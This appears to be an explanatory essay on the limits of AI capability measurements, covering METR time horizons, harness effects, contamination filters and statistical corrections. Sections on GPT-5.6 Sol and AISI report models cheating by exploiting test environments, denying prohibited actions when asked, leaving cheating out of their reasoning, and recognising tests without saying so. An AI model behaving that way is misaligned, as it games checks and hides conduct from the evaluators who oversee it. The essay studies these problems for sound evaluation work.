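The data support the claim that Mythos Preview's horizon on tasks like these exceeds about 8 hours much better than the claim that it exceeds 16. The lower end of the interval is 8.5 hours, and 16 hours is the point where METR stops trusting the test. Reporting the horizon as "at least 16 hours" would therefore mistake the test's limit for a lower bound on the model's horizon.

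### How far the analysis changes the reading

METR also examined how analyzing the same results differently changes estimates near the limit. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure that had raised recent models' horizons by up to about 20%. A METR researcher then tried other reasonable analysis choices, mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, then the model closest to the test's limit.

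| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected model | 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours |
| Rough correction for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Publicly available tasks left out | 7.2 hours |
| Public tasks left out and human times corrected | 5.3 hours |

In the second row, the researcher changed some failures to successes and the reading fell by a quarter. The logistic curve treats failure on a very easy task as almost impossible, but agents occasionally fail such tasks. These failures flatten the fitted curve, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing them makes the curve steeper and lowers the reading. For a model in the middle of the range, tasks on both sides would constrain the curve, but for Opus 4.6, failures on tasks of a few minutes affected an estimate of whether it could do tasks that take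 a human a day and a half.

Errors in the human times also inflate the horizons of the strongest models. The researcher estimated that about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that METR's estimates for tasks without human times are a little less accurate. The tasks with the longest recorded times will therefore include many whose times are too high, just as the highest scorers in an exam include some who were lucky. Correcting for this reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, but the correction relies on extrapolation, and the researcher could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

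Leaving out public tasks is normally a way to check for contamination. Here the drop came mostly from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The researcher explains that when so few tasks are hard enough to be informative, a few can change a reading substantially.

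Nearly all of these alternatives lie within the interval METR had already published, so it would not have misled readers who took it seriously. But most of them are below the 12-hour estimate that people quoted. Some corrections raise the estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out, and the horizons rose by 28–47%.

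### Readings and growth rates have different limits

ErnestScribbler, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, found that the growth rate is much more reliable than the individual readings. If the human times were all too long or too short by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. Yet the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change how fast they grow.

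Errors that differ between short and long tasks don't cancel in this way. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time. Results also changed when METR enlarged the test in January. The readings for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, GPT-5's rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 went from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and the new doubling time is still within the old interval. So errors in human times affect the growth rate less than they affect any single horizon, but the growth rate is less robust to a change of tasks.

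### Task length is only one dimension

A reading below 16 hours does not necessarily hold for other kinds of work, because the limit applies to METR's mix of tasks, most of which are self-contained software problems with a clear, automatically checkable goal. According to the author's notes, horizons are similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. A model with a 10-hour horizon on METR's tasks might therefore have a horizon of only 6 to 15 minutes when operating a computer by sight, although both figures are below 16 hours. Agents also do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length.

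The time a task takes humans may not be the right scale for some kinds of work. OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs and found no relation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it. Price should roughly reflect the hours involved, and METR's notes leave the result unexplained. If success doesn't fall as tasks get longer, the logistic curve has no meaningful 50% crossing, so the calculated horizon would not be useful.

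Within one company, too, agents' success depends on the kind of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working on their own succeeded at 79% of its researchers' tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. An evaluator who knew only how long each task would take a person would miss that difference.

### METR's new tasks of November 2026

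In September, before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR tested it on five tasks chosen to assess AI research ability. According to METR, one of the tasks was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. On 20 November, METR published a wider update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

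The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier version. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks of about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour reading would have been well outside the previous test's range. Whether it is within the new test's range depends on how many week-long tasks the test contains, how many of them have real human times, and how many the best models still fail. The 16-hour limit came from the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks and doesn't automatically apply to a different set.

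Other new tasks depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. This is good evidence that the models can't yet do the job to METR's standard. But because every model failed, counting useful designs can't show which model came closest or whether newer models did better. METR would need easier versions of the task, or a finer scale than useful or not useful, to measure that.

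### The harness as a test condition

The software around a model, called a harness, can affect its score as much as the tasks do. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can explore game-like environments without instructions, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a solution. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that at its launch on 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on this test with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

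The Standard harness runs different companies' models under the same conditions. Astra's 62.7% therefore measures how well it does with general-purpose software, and is the score to compare with other models' results on that harness. The Provider Adapter preserves an OpenAI model's reasoning state during the game, so the 99.9% measures how well Astra does when it can build on its earlier thinking. That score is more relevant to a customer who will use Astra with similar software, or to an evaluator who wants to know the most it can do. Comparing the 99.9% with a rival's score on the Standard harness would mix the difference between the models with the difference between the harnesses.

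The 37-point gap comes from the change of harness, not from an error in either score, and neither score is a correction of the other. A company that runs Astra in its own software has a third set of conditions, and its result could be close to either score or far from both. The harness also changed where Astra stood in the test's range. At 62.7% a stronger model could still show an improvement, but at 99.9% there is almost no room left, so with that harness ARC-AGI-3 can no longer usefully measure improvement over Astra.

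Changing the harness sometimes has a smaller effect. When METR moved from its own evaluation software to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, it ran five models on the same tasks with both. The estimated horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes for o3 and rose from 122 to 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These changes are small compared with the intervals around the estimates, and only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different success rates. Unlike Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, METR's results with one harness were a reasonable guide to its results with the other, but METR had to run both to find this out.

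### A procedure for finding the range

The practices of chemists and METR suggest a procedure for other tests. It is easiest to follow using the example of the coding assistant that passed 75% of 400 tasks.

1. **List the conditions.** The evaluators write down whatever could plausibly change the score: task length, programming language, tidiness, harness, budget, scoring rule and model version. They also state the purpose, for example to predict a company's success rate to within 10 points.

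2. **Check how much data there is along each condition.** The test might have 150 tasks that take under an hour but only 8 that take over four hours. With 8 tasks and a 75% success rate, the standard error is 15 points, so the test can't give a useful figure for long tasks. The evaluators should also look for groups where the assistant passes or fails nearly everything.

3. **Vary one condition at a time.** They could double the budget and leave everything else the same. If the score rises from 75% to 83%, the original result holds only for the original budget. This can miss conditions that act together, since a larger budget may help only if the harness lets the model save notes. A few runs that change two conditions at once would reveal the most likely combinations.

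4. **Test cases with known answers.** Chemists add a known amount of a substance to a sample and see whether the method finds it. Evaluators can submit solutions that they know to be correct or faulty and see whether the scoring program recognises them. They can also simulate results for imaginary models with known horizons, fit the curve, and see how far off the estimates are. Another check is to hide the longest tasks, estimate a model's horizon from the rest, and compare it with the estimate from the full test.

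5. **Repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices.** These include another curve, another way of weighting the tasks or another rule for doubtful runs. The last of these can decide the result, as METR found in June 2026 when GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how it treated cheating.

6. **Set the limit where the conclusion changes.** Small changes in the number don't matter if they leave the decision the same.

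The last step means one reading can be good enough for one claim and too uncertain for another. Suppose a developer has to add safeguards when a model's horizon exceeds 4 hours, and stronger ones when it exceeds 8. The analyses of Claude Opus 4.6 gave horizons between 5.3 and 12 hours. All of these estimates are above 4 hours, as is the whole interval from 5 to 66 hours. But some estimates are below 8 hours and others are above it, so the test can't show whether the model has crossed the higher threshold.

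The procedure can't find a limit that depends on a condition nobody has listed or varied. If all 400 tasks come from English-language projects, repeating the analysis won't reveal that the assistant does worse when the documentation is in Japanese. The range also needs rechecking when the model or the harness changes, as in chemistry when a method moves to another laboratory. For example, a stronger model may pass nearly all the tasks that were informative for its predecessor.

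### Limits chosen after the results

Suppose the coding assistant's 400 tasks are divided equally between five programming languages, and its true success rate is 75% in each. With 80 tasks per language, the scores will still differ by chance, and the lowest will on average be about 5.6 points below 75%. If the evaluators decide that the tasks in that language are unrepresentative and declare it outside the test's range, the average of the other four will be about 1.4 points too high. Evaluators can usually find an explanation for the low score, and it may sound convincing even though the difference is due to chance.

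If the evaluators had excluded the language before they saw any scores, the remaining average would have been unbiased. The size of the bias depends on how many limits they could have chosen and how noisy the groups' scores are. Its direction depends on what they want to show. In a safety test, evaluators who hope for a low misbehaviour rate will be more inclined to question the scenarios in which the model misbehaved most.

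Several facts suggest that METR didn't add its 16-hour notice in response to the reading for Mythos Preview, although it published both on the same day. In January it had already warned that the test had few tasks that the newest models couldn't do, and the shortage of long tasks was visible without any result from Mythos Preview. METR also kept the reading on its chart and applied the notice to every model. Still, it chose the exact figure of 16 hours when it could see which model would be affected, and a limit of 12 or 20 hours might have been just as easy to defend.

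Evaluators can avoid the problem by choosing their criterion before they test a new model, as the chemistry guideline requires. They might decide, for example, to stop reporting exact horizons once the typical interval extends more than a factor of three either side of the estimate. Simulations of the imaginary 180-task test would put that limit a little above 17 hours, without using the next model's score. If evaluators discover a fault only after the results are in, they can report the score with and without the excluded cases and say when they chose the limit.

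## What is gained and lost by discarding the suspect results?

Suppose the coding assistant's evaluators find out which 100 of its 400 test tasks had leaked. They drop those tasks and score the other 300, which gives 68%, the same as the assistant's success rate on its users' jobs. To correct the full score of 75% instead, they would have needed to know, at least roughly, that exposure raised the success rate on the leaked tasks by 28 points. The main argument for keeping only the trusted part of a result is that evaluators can identify the distorted cases without having to model the distortion.

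That example is favourable, because the leaked tasks were no easier than the others and the evaluators identified all of them. Even so, shrinking the test raised the standard error from 2.2 points to 2.7. Discarding results can also change the target quantity. If the evaluators had dropped every messy task, their score would describe only tidy work. And it can introduce a *selection effect*, a distortion caused by systematic differences between the results kept and those removed. If the leaked tasks had been the easiest, the remaining 300 would be harder than the test as a whole, and their score would be too low.

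### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks and ran into all of these problems. In some runs the model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods the task did not allow, which METR calls cheating. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested on the same harness. It calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

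| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. An estimate of 270 hours would instead put it far ahead of anything METR had measured. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. When the suspect results are discarded, the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, although no task in the test would take a person more than 30 hours.

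### Why discarding removed the most useful tasks

Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The tasks that a model as strong as Sol passes about half the time are long ones, and METR had few long tasks to begin with.

The imaginary 180-task test from the previous section shows how much the choice of tasks matters. It has 30 tasks at each of six lengths, from 1 minute to about 17 hours. For a model with a true horizon of 17 hours, the same formula gives these intervals:

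| Tasks discarded | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|
| None | 6 to 46 hours |
| All 30 one-minute tasks | 6 to 47 hours |
| All 30 seventeen-hour tasks | 3 to 102 hours |

The one-minute tasks and the 17-hour tasks each make up a sixth of the test. Discarding the one-minute tasks makes almost no difference, because the model passes about 98% of them, but discarding the 17-hour tasks more than doubles the upper end of the interval. These figures reflect only the loss of data and assume the discarded tasks were otherwise typical.

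Leaked questions may be cheaper to lose. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model a question's power to separate strong models as

$$d = \phi(\theta - c)\,(1 - z)$$

where θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, *z* is how far the question has been exposed, and φ is largest when difficulty and ability match. They argue that easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and those circulate less. If so, the leaked questions are mostly ones that no longer separated the best models. Cheating may follow the opposite pattern, since a model has most use for a shortcut when the permitted solution is hard to find.

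### What each treatment assumes

Suppose a hypothetical model does 100 runs on long tasks and cheats in 50 of them. It could have passed 40 of the 100 by permitted means. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, it might cheat in 45 of the 60 runs it could not have passed properly and 5 of the 40 it could. If it cheats at random, it cheats in half of each group.

| Treatment of the 50 cheating runs | Cheats mostly when stuck | Cheats at random |
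|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 35% | 20% |
| Discard them | 70% | 40% |
| Count them as successes | 85% | 70% |

The correct score is 40% in both columns. Discarding the cheating runs gives that score only if the model would have passed them as often as it passed the others. If the model cheats when it is stuck, the remaining runs are mainly ones it found manageable, and the score is 30 points too high. Counting the cheating runs as failures is accurate only if the model could not have passed any of them without cheating, and counting them as successes is accurate only if it could have passed them all. We can't tell from METR's three horizons alone how often Sol cheated on tasks it could have done.

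Sol's horizon could fall outside the range of 11.3 to 270 hours. Extra passes on short tasks can lower a horizon by making the fitted curve steeper, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6. If Sol could have properly passed the short tasks on which it cheated, but not the long ones, its horizon might therefore be below 11.3 hours. Undetected cheating would also make the 11.3-hour figure too high, because METR would have counted those runs as successes.

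How to treat cheating runs also depends on what is being measured. A customer who needs work done within the rules can count every cheating run as a failure without assuming anything about what the model could have done instead. In the example, that customer wants the 35% or the 20%, not the 40%. But METR warns that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the figure may not hold for a customer who words instructions differently. The same figure would be too low for someone who wants to know the most a model could do.

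Evaluators can avoid these assumptions by closing the shortcut and running the task again, as Anthropic did for 11 flagged answers on BrowseComp. Claude Opus 4.6 still got 8 right on the rerun. Discarding the answers would have meant assuming it would get 9 or 10 right, in line with its score on the rest of the test. Eleven questions are too few to show which assumption is best in general, and a model may find another shortcut on the second attempt.

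METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based these conclusions on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That evidence is less independent than METR's own test would have been, and a trend can't rule out that one model is well above it. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

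### Why a filtered set is not a clean set

Every way of handling suspect results depends on finding them. Suppose 300 of a test's 1,000 questions have leaked, and a filter misses 40% of the leaked ones and wrongly removes 5% of the clean ones.

| | Leaked | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Removed | 180 | 35 | 215 |
| Kept | 120 | 665 | 785 |

Of the questions kept, 120 of 785 have leaked, or about 15%. In general, if a share *c* of the questions has leaked, the filter misses a share *m* of those and wrongly removes a share *f* of the clean ones, the share still leaked is

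$$\frac{cm}{cm + (1-c)(1-f)}$$

If exposure raises scores on leaked questions by 28 points, the filter reduces the inflation in the overall score from 8.4 points to 4.3. The filter would have to catch about 98% of the leaked questions to bring their share of the remaining questions down to 1%.

Removing the 35 clean questions by mistake can lower the score, whereas the missed leaks raise it. Many detectors treat unusual confidence as a sign of a leak, so they may remove clean questions that the model can answer confidently without one. If the model would pass 68% of all the clean questions, including all 35 of those removed, its success rate on the remaining clean questions would be 66.3%.

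Evaluators rarely know a filter's error rates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, and found attempts by every model it checked. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* estimates how often this monitor misses cheating by running it on examples that people had already identified. It presents these miss rates as lower bounds, since the examples would not include cases that are hard for both people and the monitor to spot.

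AISI also could not rely on the models to reveal the suspect runs. They did not consistently admit to prohibited actions when asked, and they often left the cheating out of their written reasoning. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts for the capability results it publishes, which slows the work down.

### Comparing kept and removed items of equal difficulty

A score can drop after filtering because the filter removed the easier questions, though evaluators often take the drop as evidence that the removed questions had leaked. Suppose nothing has leaked from a 400-task test, but a faulty detector flags 100 of the tasks, most of them easy. The model passes 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones.

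| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 20 | 82% |
| Kept | 120 | 180 | 66% |
| Whole test | 200 | 200 | 70% |

The model scores 16 points higher on the flagged tasks because a larger share of them are easy. It passes 90% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones in both groups, so the gap isn't evidence of contamination. The evaluators can also use the difficulty labels to correct the score. The whole test was half easy and half hard, and weighting the kept tasks to match brings the score from 66% back to 70%.

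Difficulty has to be measured by something a leak could not have changed. The model's own success rate is unsuitable because a hard task whose answer has leaked would look easy. Human results are better. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes how the new arithmetic problems in GSM1k were matched to the old ones by the share of people who solved them, the number of steps in the solution and the size of the answer.

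Human results can also have selection effects. METR leaves out failed attempts when it estimates how long tasks take people, and those attempts are more likely to come from people who found the task hard. This makes difficult tasks look shorter than they are, which is why the horizons rose when ErnestScribbler took the failed attempts into account.

The two groups can differ in more than difficulty. Under a stricter standard that Braun proposes, if nothing had leaked, someone who saw only a question's text should do no better than chance at guessing which group it came from. Old and new questions usually don't meet this standard because their topics and vocabulary differ. Researchers can estimate the effect of such differences and subtract it, but the estimate adds noise. When Braun looked for signs of exposure in a model's activations, one seemingly significant result (*p* = 0.0075) was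 no longer significant (*p* = 0.0745) after Braun accounted for the uncertainty in the adjustment.

Matching also works only if at least some items of every kind are kept. For the long tasks where METR had to discard all of Sol's runs, no results remained to compare or reweight.

### Dropping transcripts that mention a test

Safety evaluators face the same problem when they discard transcripts in which a model says it is being tested, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. The earlier hypothetical model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it takes the situation for real and in 2% when it suspects a test. It suspects a test in 500 of 1,000 test cases, so the unfiltered test measures 6% instead of the true 10%.

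If the model mentions its suspicion in 90% of the cases where it has one, the evaluators drop 450 transcripts and keep 550, including 50 where the model was suspicious but didn't say so. They measure a misbehaviour rate of 9.3%, which is close to the true rate. If a second model behaves identically but mentions its suspicion only 10% of the time, they drop 50 transcripts and keep 950, including 450 with unmentioned suspicion. The measured rate falls to 6.2%, so the second model looks safer only because it mentions its suspicion less often.

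Real models may differ in this way. According to Transformer, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI cautions in Sol's system card that this could mean the model recognised tests less often or that it recognised them without saying so. In either case, discarding the transcripts in which a model says it suspects a test would keep more of Sol's transcripts, and the number kept would not show which explanation was right.

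Dropping the transcripts can also change the mix of scenarios. If blatant scenarios arouse suspicion and also tempt the model most, the evaluators will mainly remove the strongest temptations, and the measured rate may fall. And if the model would be equally suspicious of a real request, the removed transcripts belonged in the estimate. The hypothetical model's true rate would then be 6%, and the filtered rate of 9.3% would be further from it than the unfiltered rate.

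### How particle physicists report a restricted result

In some other fields, researchers routinely restrict a measurement to the cases they can measure well. Particle physicists want to know how often collisions produce a particular particle, a rate they express as a *cross section*. Some of the resulting particles fly off where the detector can't measure them, so physicists often report a *fiducial cross section*. *Stairway to discovery* (2024), a review of results from the CMS detector at the Large Hadron Collider, defines this as the part of the cross section that meets stated requirements on the particles' motion. Physicists choose those requirements so that the detector can measure a large share of the events that meet them.

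To get from the fiducial rate to the total rate, physicists divide by the *acceptance*, the share of all events that would fall within the region according to theory and simulation:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{fiducial}}}{A}$$

Suppose the fiducial rate is 600 units and a simulation estimates that 60% of events fall inside the region. The total is then 1,000. If a better simulation later lowers that share to 50%, the total becomes 1,200, but the fiducial rate is still 600. *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) describes the fiducial rate as the experimenters' main interest and leaves calculating the total to theorists. It also advises defining the region so that the result depends as little as possible on the simulation software available at the time.

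The extra uncertainty in the total can be modest. For the W and Z particles, *Precision measurement and interpretation of inclusive W+, W− and Z/γ\* production* (2016) reports a theoretical uncertainty in the acceptance of typically 1.5–2.0%, which still made the totals significantly less certain than the fiducial rates.

A fiducial result also needs some correction, because imperfect measurement can make an event outside the region appear to be inside it. *Observation and measurement of Higgs boson decays to WW* (2014) estimates from simulation that 85% of the measured signal events in one category were truly within the region, but only 63% in another. AI evaluators would similarly have to correct for leaked questions that their filter had missed.

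The coding assistant's evaluators could report their results in the same way, giving the 68% score on the 300 tasks without a known leak as one figure and a prediction for a particular company as another. The 68% would still be useful, but the prediction would be much less certain than in physics. Physicists have a well-tested theory of what happens outside the region, while AI evaluators usually have no comparable theory of how success on their tasks relates to success on other work.

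### Trimming cases that have no comparison

Researchers in economics and medicine often compare people who received a treatment with people who didn't, even though the treatment wasn't assigned at random. If almost everyone with certain characteristics received it, there is hardly anyone to compare them with. *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2009) gives a simple rule for whom to drop. Researchers estimate each person's *propensity score*, the probability that someone with those characteristics receives the treatment, and drop everyone whose score is below 0.1 or above 0.9.

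Trimming of this kind can make an estimate more precise even though it removes data. Suppose a study of a training course includes 500 younger and 500 older people. Half of the younger people took the course, but only 10 of the older ones did. The standard error of the estimated effect, in standard deviations of the outcome, is 0.17 for the whole group and 0.09 for the younger people alone. Dropping the older people almost halves the standard error because so few of them took the course that the effect on them can't be estimated precisely.

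In an earlier version of the article, *Moving the Goalposts* (2006), Crump and colleagues apply their method to well-known data on a job-training programme. Most people in the comparison group were very different from the trainees, and the method drops 2,363 of the 2,675 cases. The estimate for the remaining 312 has 40% of the variance of a standard estimate of the effect on trainees.

Crump and colleagues acknowledge that the 312 people are not the population anyone originally wanted to study. They call the new quantity the "optimal subpopulation average treatment effect" and accept that researchers may lose external validity in exchange for a more reliable answer about fewer people. They suggest reporting this estimate alongside the less precise one for the full population, and point out that a restricted estimate can be enough when the question is whether a treatment harms at least some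 group. Researchers who need the effect for everyone can keep the original target and accept more uncertainty. The usual confidence intervals can be badly distorted when overlap is poor, so Rothe (2017) develops intervals for this purpose in *Robust Confidence Intervals for Average Treatment Effects under Limited Overlap*.

Crump and colleagues decide which cases to drop using people's characteristics and whether they received the treatment, without looking at the outcomes. This prevents researchers from choosing a subset because it gives the answer they want. AI evaluators can follow the same rule when dropping questions known to have leaked before the test began. Cheating is harder to handle this way because it happens during the run and may depend on whether the model was about to fail. Evaluators could instead drop a whole task, for every model, if inspecting its environment shows that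 a shortcut exists. They would also lose some honest runs, and they should report the result as a time horizon for tasks without a known shortcut.

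## When can the whole result be corrected instead?

Evaluators can keep all the suspect results and calculate what the score would have been without the distortion. A cook does the same by subtracting 200 g from the reading of a kitchen scale that shows 200 g when empty. This works because the cook knows what is wrong with the scale, has measured the error separately, and has reason to think it stays the same with flour on the scale. If the error grew with the load, subtracting 200 g would give the wrong weight for heavy bags.

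To correct a test score, evaluators likewise have to know what distorted it, estimate the size of the distortion from independent data, and have grounds for applying that estimate to this model and this test.

### One test score under four treatments

Suppose 300 of a test's 1,000 questions have leaked, and the evaluators know which ones. A model answers 90% of the leaked questions correctly and 60% of the other 700, so its raw score is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69%. If the evaluators discard the leaked questions, the score is 60%.

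To correct the score instead, they test models of similar ability that never saw the leaked questions. These models score 75% on the 300 leaked questions and 60% on the other 700, so the leaked questions were easier even without the leak. If the model would also have scored 75% on them without the leak, its overall score would have been 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 60% = 64.5%.

Even without reference models, the evaluators can set limits on what the model would have scored without the leak, if they assume that the leak never turned a right answer into a wrong one. The model answered 270 leaked questions correctly, and it might have answered anywhere from none to all of them correctly without the leak. Adding its 420 correct answers on the other questions gives a total between 420 and 690, or 42% to 69%.

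| Treatment | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the score alone | 69% | How many of these 1,000 questions does the model get right now? |
| Discard the leaked questions | 60% | How many of the 700 unleaked questions does it get right? |
| Correct the score | 64.5% | How many of the 1,000 would it have got right without the leak, if it resembles the reference models? |
| Give bounds | 42–69% | How many could it have got right without the leak, if leaks never hurt? |

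The model scores 30 points higher on the leaked questions, but only half of that gap comes from having seen them. Correcting for the whole gap would subtract 9 points from the raw score, twice as much as the leak added.

The correction depends on how closely the reference models resemble the model under test. Suppose the reference models had scored 65% on the leaked questions and 50% on the rest. The evaluators could assume that the leaked questions are 15 points easier for every model, which again gives 64.5%. If they assumed instead that the ratio between the two success rates is the same for every model, they would get 65.4%, and if they assumed the same ratio of odds, 64.1%. The choice of assumption makes little difference here because the reference models are fairly close in ability to the model under test and less than a third of the questions leaked. It would matter more if the reference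 models were much weaker.

Braun recommends estimating difficulty from models that predate the benchmark or whose training data someone has checked. Such models can be hard to find, as Xiao and Cheng's study showed.

### Planting leaks in order to measure them

Evaluators usually have only a rough idea of which questions leaked. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers leak some test questions on purpose. The developer puts some of the questions into the training data a known number of times and keeps others out. After training, it can learn from the two groups how the model's confidence in a question's wording relates to the chance that the model saw it. The corrected score is then

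$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[c_i k_i + (1-c_i)\,y_i\right]$$

where *c*<sub>i</sub> is the estimated probability that question *i* leaked, *k*<sub>i</sub> is the estimated probability that the model would have answered it correctly without a leak, and *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the model did answer it correctly and 0 if it didn't. The formula trusts the recorded answer on questions that probably didn't leak and replaces it with a prediction on those that probably did. In the 1,000-question example, *c* is 1 and *k* is 0.75 for each leaked question, which gives 64.5% again.

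Wei and colleagues tested this on pairs of language models with 8 billion parameters. Both models in a pair had the same training, except that one was also trained on test questions, so the other's score serves as the correct one. They repeatedly drew sets of 500 questions, 30% of them leaked, from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points. The method in the middle column gives each question less weight the more likely it is to have leaked, which is a gradual form of discarding.

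| Leaked questions | No correction | Likely leaks discounted | Combined correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, seen once | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, seen 16 times | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, seen 64 or 256 times | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy, seen 64 or 256 times | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium, seen 64 or 256 times | 10.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard, seen 64 or 256 times | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The combined correction works very well when the leak is heavy and the leaked questions are typical of the test. When the leaked questions are easy, the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway, so the raw score is almost exact and the correction makes it 11 points wrong. When the hard questions leak, discounting them leaves a test that is too easy, and the score is still 15 points off even after the combined correction. Evaluators need some evidence about which kind of question leaked before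 they can tell whether a correction will help.

Correcting a small distortion can also add more error than it removes. After a single exposure, the leak detectors did little better than guessing, and the combined correction did slightly worse than no correction.

Ten planted questions were enough to calibrate the leak detector, although predicting what the model would have answered took several hundred. A detector calibrated on passages from Wikipedia also worked on the benchmarks, so a developer might not have to plant questions from every test. But the developer has to plant the material before training, so outsiders can't use the method, and it can't be used on models that already exist. Wei and colleagues also studied only exact copies. Leaked paraphrases are harder to detect and could make the correction fail.

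### Correcting for an imperfect grader

A correction for grading errors is much older. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening, and evaluators now apply it to language models that grade other models. Suppose a grader reads transcripts and flags misbehaviour. Its *sensitivity* is the share of misbehaving transcripts that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless transcripts that it leaves unflagged. If the true misbehaviour rate is θ, the grader flags

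$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity}\times\theta + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\theta)$$

of all transcripts. Solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, and flags 5% of 10,000 transcripts. The corrected rate is (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 2.6%. This means about 260 transcripts contain misbehaviour, and the grader correctly flags 208 of them. It also flags 3% of the 9,740 harmless ones, so about 292 of the 500 flags are false.

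The correction is sensitive to small errors because it subtracts one small number from another. If the specificity is 96% instead of 97%, the corrected rate falls by half.

| Specificity | Corrected misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| 99% | 5.1% |
| 98% | 3.8% |
| 97% | 2.6% |
| 96% | 1.3% |
| 95% | 0% |
| 94% | Below zero |

Sensitivity matters far less here. With specificity at 97%, lowering sensitivity from 80% to 70% raises the corrected rate only to 3.0%, and raising it to 90% lowers the rate only to 2.3%. Small changes in specificity also matter much less when the outcome is common. If the same grader marked answers and passed 70% of them, reducing its specificity from 97% to 96% would change the corrected success rate only from 87.0% to 86.8%.

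Evaluators estimate both error rates from transcripts that people have labelled. If a grader wrongly flags 3 of 100 harmless transcripts, its true false-alarm rate could be from about 1% to 8.5%, and the corrected misbehaviour rate could be from zero to about 5%. Evaluators would need roughly 4,500 labelled harmless transcripts to narrow the false-alarm range to 2.5% to 3.5%. The corrected rate would then lie between about 2.0% and 3.2%.

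Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance that includes the labelling:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

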